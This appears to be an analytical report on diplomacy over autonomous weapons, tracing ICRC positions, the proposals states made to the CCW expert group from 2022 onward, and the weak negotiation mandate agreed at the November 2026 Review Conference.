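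The ICRC could have replied more directly, and its president had nearly done so three months earlier. Maurer (2021), in *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society*, told the Sixth Review Conference that the CCW constrains weapons that have "or are foreseen to have" unacceptable consequences. On that reading, states can act before a weapon causes casualties, as they did with blinding lasers.

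Some battlefield evidence existed by then. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes a report by United Nations experts on fighting in Libya in March 2020. The experts wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a loitering munition, had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. They said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Article 36 saw this as a clear sign that such weapons were coming into use. The quoted passage does not establish that a Kargu-2 chose a human target by itself, because the same sentence also mentions remotely engaged targets, and the experts describe the weapons' capabilities rather than a particular strike.

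### The July session and the ICRC's response

Iwamoto records two ICRC comments on Damico's draft report, both on 27 July. The ICRC welcomed the draft's recognition that IHL requires human judgement in context. It also pointed out that "unintended engagements", which the draft recommended measures against, is not a term of IHL. The phrase was central to the American-led paper, where it covered unintended strikes on both civilians and military targets. American delegates considered this breadth an advantage, but it is awkward in a legal text because IHL treats a strike on the wrong tank very differently from a strike on civilians.

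Chile and Mexico proposed adding a ban on weapons whose effects nobody could sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which is almost exactly the ICRC's formula. Damico's list of weapons to rule out did not include those that target people. Stop Killer Robots asked for them to be added, but Iwamoto does not record the ICRC doing so in the debate.

The ICRC published its second statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2022), in the week after the session. It identified three points of common ground in Damico's draft: that complying with IHL requires human judgement and control suited to the context, that armed forces must never use some types of autonomous weapon, and that states should control and limit the rest through concrete measures. By then, the GGE had deleted the passages on which all three points were based. Many states shared these points, but "common ground" overstated the agreement,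 since Russia had called the attempt to ban some weapons premature.

The ICRC regretted that the adopted conclusions did not acknowledge the specific challenges of autonomous weapons or give any direction on effective measures, which is a fair description of the text. It then called for "immediate, concrete steps at the international level to pave the way towards treaty negotiations".

In March the ICRC welcomed the GGE's continued work and said it was confident that states would find a way to start negotiations. By July it was impatient with the result, though it still ended by expressing confidence. Despite its impatience, it asked only for steps to pave the way towards negotiations. This was, strictly speaking, a smaller request than Maurer's in December 2021, when he asked the parties for "a decision to start negotiations".

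The ICRC did not name Russia or mention the two lost days in either statement. We can infer little from the March omission, because the ICRC may have finished that text before the dispute began. By July it knew what had happened, and it praised Damico's "tireless efforts" and expressed regret without blaming any state. It gave no reason for not assigning blame.

In March, the ICRC asked the High Contracting Parties to build on the GGE's mandate, but in July it directed its main appeal to "states". It did not insist in either statement that states negotiate a treaty inside the CCW. Iwamoto reports that at the parties' meeting that November, the ICRC hoped for prompt action from any forum, whether the UN General Assembly's First Committee, the Human Rights Council, or the conferences that Costa Rica and Luxembourg were planning for 2023.

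## How far did states come to share the two-tier approach?

By the end of July 2022, most states in the GGE accepted that one way forward was a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict all the others. They agreed much less on which weapons to prohibit. Several proposals would have prohibited only weapons that IHL already forbids, whereas the ICRC and some Latin American states also wanted to ban weapons that target people. States also disagreed on whether the rules should be legally binding, and had not settled this when the CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026.

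### The ten papers of 2022

Delegations gave the GGE ten written proposals that year. Boulanin sorts them by whether their sponsors thought existing IHL sufficient. Russia, the United Kingdom and a group led by the United States thought it was, and proposed voluntary measures to help armed forces comply. The United Kingdom's *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document on the application of International Humanitarian Law* (2022) is an outline for a manual. The American-led group of Australia and five other states submitted *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), a finished list that the parties could have adopted as it stood.

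States that wanted new limits submitted the other seven papers, and asked for a treaty in five of them. The *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), from Argentina and nine other states, was a plan for getting one. *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), from Argentina and ten other states, was a full text that provided for annual reports on compliance. Chile and Mexico listed elements for a treaty, Argentina and 22 other states (2022) wrote about the GGE's future work, and Venezuela submitted a paper for the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries. China backed two tiers without specifying whether the rules should be legally binding. So did Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022).

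| Proposal | Would ban | Would restrict or guide | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Nothing new; the manual would describe features incompatible with IHL | Good practice at each stage of a weapon's life | No |
| Russia | Nothing new | Voluntary measures to support compliance with IHL | No |
| Australia and five other states | Weapons that IHL already forbids | Optional limits on targets, duration, area and scale | No |
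| Finland and six other states | Weapons that cannot comply with IHL, including any "completely outside human control" | Predictability, limits on area and time, human approval of major changes to a mission | Not stated |
| China | Some autonomous weapons | The others | Not stated |
| Chile and Mexico | Weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain (their request in the July debate) | Constant human supervision | Yes |
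| Argentina and ten other states | Some autonomous weapons | The others, so that people keep meaningful control | Yes |
| ICRC, for comparison | Unpredictable weapons; weapons that target people | Targets, duration, area, scale, situations of use, supervision | Yes |

Draft Protocol VI had eight sponsors on 25 July, by Acheson's count, and eleven in the version that the United Nations issued on 9 August. The Philippine ambassador, Evan Garcia, quoted by the Philippine News Agency, said it was meant partly to stop machines "reducing humans to mere data sets", a concern close to the ICRC's ethical argument. Boulanin names Argentina and Palestine as states that, like the ICRC, recommended banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and cites a paper they submitted with eight others in September 2021.

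### The case for existing law

The British government argued for leaving the law as it was. It wrote that IHL applies to every weapon and that no new technology permits anyone to relax it. In its view, the rules already demand considerable human judgement. Distinction requires "the ability to observe, recognise and exercise situational judgement", and proportionality requires whoever decides on an attack to weigh the military advantage in a "qualitative, subjective and strategic" way. On this view, engineers, lawyers and commanders lack practical guidance on how to meet those demands when they design, test, review and use an autonomous weapon.

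The United Kingdom proposed a manual to supply that guidance, pointing to the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations and the San Remo Manual on war at sea. It called its proposal "realistic, important and deliverable". It also wanted to address ethical concerns one at a time, because concerns about research methods have little in common with concerns about a commander's accountability. It warned that the "ethics issue" would otherwise become "an intangible catch-all" that fits neither law nor practice.

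This advice is sensible for many ethical problems, but it does not address the ICRC's main one, that a machine's sensor reading determines who dies. Better testing and training would not change that.

The outline also leaves the hardest questions open. The GGE would have had to decide what level of human understanding is acceptable and "where must human control be present or absent", and the United Kingdom accepted that where states could not agree, the manual might simply collect their different methods. States negotiating a treaty would face the same questions, but they would have to settle on one rule or leave the matter out.

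The American-led principles look surprisingly like the ICRC's proposal. They have a section headed "Weapons Prohibited from Use in All Circumstances". They focus particularly on weapons whose operator "does not identify a specific target" before activation, which is nearly how the ICRC distinguishes autonomous weapons from others. Their list of ways to reduce unintended strikes includes limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and scale, much like the ICRC's.

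However, the six states made all this optional. Their prohibitions restate existing law, such as the ban on designing weapons to attack civilians. The limits are measures that a state "can include", and the parties would only "intend to" implement the principles, "as appropriate".

The head of the American delegation said repeatedly that "form should follow function", meaning that states should agree on what limits they need before deciding whether to put them in a treaty. Supporters of a treaty replied that codifying IHL is one of the CCW's functions. The American order is reasonable in itself, but it gives a state that opposes a treaty a reason never to agree on the limits.

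According to Boulanin, the states behind the British and American-led papers acknowledged in July that their proposals were not necessarily incompatible with the two-tier approach. Stop Killer Robots went further and claimed that every proposal except Russia's combined prohibitions and regulations. This is true of the American-led principles if existing prohibitions and voluntary regulations count. The claim is harder to support for the British outline, which contains no prohibition beyond a summary of current law.

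The seven European states' paper seems closer to the American-led one than Boulanin suggests by placing them among those who thought IHL insufficient. The European states start from the "recognition" that weapons which cannot comply with IHL are "de facto prohibited", and ask for further work to put this into practice "at national level". They did ask for firmer commitments, including a promise not to develop or use weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". However, armed forces seem unlikely to want weapons outside their own chain of command.

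### Three weapons under the European and ICRC tests

The ICRC's test and the seven European states' test both permit the warship's missile defence system. The crew activate it under orders, know roughly how it will behave and can switch it off, which is what the European states ask for. The ICRC would confine it to targets such as missiles and to places without civilians, and a ship on the open sea meets both limits. The two tests might give different results if the crew left the system in automatic mode in a busy port. The ICRC's limits on situations of use could forbid that outright, whereas the European states would have commanders set limits of space and time that "may vary according to the situation and context".

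The ICRC would want states to ban a drone that an infantry unit launches to search one square kilometre for twenty minutes and strike anything whose heat and outline match a person carrying a rifle. The ban would apply however well the drone performed in trials, because its target profile represents a person.

The European states would not ban the drone as such, because an officer ordered the launch and fixed the area and the time, so it is not completely outside human control. The unit could use it only if it could do so in accordance with IHL, which would depend on how well the drone distinguishes a fighter from a shepherd with a gun or a surrendering soldier. The government that owns the drone would judge this in its own legal review.

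In practice the two tests might often give the same answer. A government that shared the ICRC's doubts about using such weapons lawfully should reject the drone under the European test too. A government with more confidence in its engineers would approve it, and other states could do little except disagree. The ICRC's rule would take the decision away from national lawyers. It would also ban a drone that could tell the difference and flew only where there were no civilians. A government that expects to have such a drone one day has a reason to prefer the European wording.

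The third weapon is a loitering munition whose software keeps learning in flight, so that neither its developers nor its commander can tell what it will attack. The ICRC would ban it for being unpredictable. The European states' conditions on use would also rule it out, because people must "at all times have sufficient assurance" that the weapon will act foreseeably and must understand it well enough to predict and explain its behaviour. Even the American-led principles call for weapons whose effects people can anticipate and control, "as may be required" by IHL in the circumstances.

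So hardly anyone was defending weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. Disagreement would start with less extreme cases, such as software that stopped learning before deployment but still makes errors nobody can explain. Both the European states and the ICRC rely on the word "sufficient" for such cases, and neither defined it.

Under the European conditions, users should be able to deactivate a weapon "unless technically not feasible". If the enemy has jammed the link to a drone, its user could perhaps rely on that exception, whereas the ICRC wanted someone able to step in.

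### Counting supporters in 2022

After the July session the ICRC wrote that "more and more states" supported binding rules. It was probably right about the trend, but the number of supporters is hard to establish. The longest list of individual sponsors on any of the ten papers has 23 states. Two of them, Liechtenstein and Nigeria, are missing from the list of 73 participating parties in the report of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2022), so the 23 cannot be treated as a share of the 73. Counting every member of the Non-Aligned Movement, which submitted its own paper, would add many more states, but a bloc's paper does not show what each member would accept in a negotiation. India, for example, belongs to the movement but was sceptical about negotiations.

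In October 2022 Austria delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons for 70 states, a large group for this subject, to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The states expressed concern about these weapons, but their statement left room for principles and good practices as well as firmer limits. It is therefore poor evidence that they wanted a treaty, and no evidence that they wanted the ICRC's ban on targeting people.

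### From the 2023 report to the 2026 draft

In May 2023 the GGE adopted conclusions with a two-tier structure. Under these, states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, and should, when necessary, limit the targets, duration, area and scale of other autonomous weapons. This was progress on 2022, when the GGE had removed nearly all such language from its report. But the conclusions were not binding, and they followed the American-led version of two tiers much more closely than the ICRC's.

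The ICRC responded by urging states to launch formal negotiations. It saw momentum outside the GGE, above all in a communiqué from 32 Latin American and Caribbean states that February. The communiqué called for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations.

From 2024 to 2026 the GGE worked on a set of elements for an instrument, which its chair developed as a "rolling text". In June 2026 the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* described that text as a robust framework for an instrument based on a "widely supported" two-tier approach, and described the approach as including a ban on weapons that target people directly. The general two-tier approach did have wide support by then, but the next draft showed that a version with this ban did not.

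The ICRC's August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) is a detailed response to that draft, and the ICRC welcomed much of it. The draft would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. It also called for human judgement and control, testing in realistic and varied conditions, and weapons whose workings people can trace and explain. The draft therefore contained most of what the ICRC had asked for in 2022 on unpredictable weapons.

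The draft contained no ban on targeting people. The GGE had also removed a rule, still present in December 2025, that would have limited autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wanted this limit because other objects, such as a civilian bus an army is using temporarily, can stop being lawful targets before the weapon strikes.

The ICRC asked for both rules. Its proposed ban would cover any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. Looking beyond the battlefield, it also argued that armed groups, criminals and police forces might acquire these weapons, even though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

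Yet it did not make either rule a condition for starting negotiations. It called the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty in 2027, and said any future instrument would need the missing rules. This was a reasonable choice, since negotiations had to begin before states could add rules during them. The risk was that states would treat the incomplete draft as the most they had to discuss.

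On 4 September, the last day of the GGE's session, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported diplomats' fears that US and Russian opposition would prevent agreement. The GGE did adopt a report, but Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it "heavily watered-down".

### The November 2026 mandate

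Support for new rules had grown a great deal by the Review Conference. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records the October vote for a General Assembly resolution. Halfway through the conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These figures measure different things, because the United Nations has 193 members and the CCW has 128 parties. The 98 is a better indication of support for new rules, since voting for a resolution commits a government to very little. The Swissinfo report reproduced by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also gives a figure of nearly 100 countries in favour of negotiating a binding ban.

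Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Løvold reports that a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states would have accepted a one-year deadline. After the conference got past Russia's objection to its agenda, delegations spent the rest of the week weakening the plan until nobody would block it. By Thursday evening they had put every operative part in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed. On Friday they tried a "framework protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

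At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, both phrases had been removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the resulting rules could be legally binding or optional.

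These talks took place behind closed doors, and the account of who objected to which word comes largely from Løvold, who favours a treaty. US opposition is better documented. Swissinfo lists the United States among the states that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says activists accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

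The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but allowed that one could see the glass as half empty. The new mandate goes slightly further than the GGE's previous one. In November 2023 the parties, including the United States, had agreed that the GGE should formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature. The new mandate calls for the instrument itself, but it does not commit states to making it binding or mention the two tiers.

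The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument and renewed its call for one. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would now have to seek rules outside the CCW.
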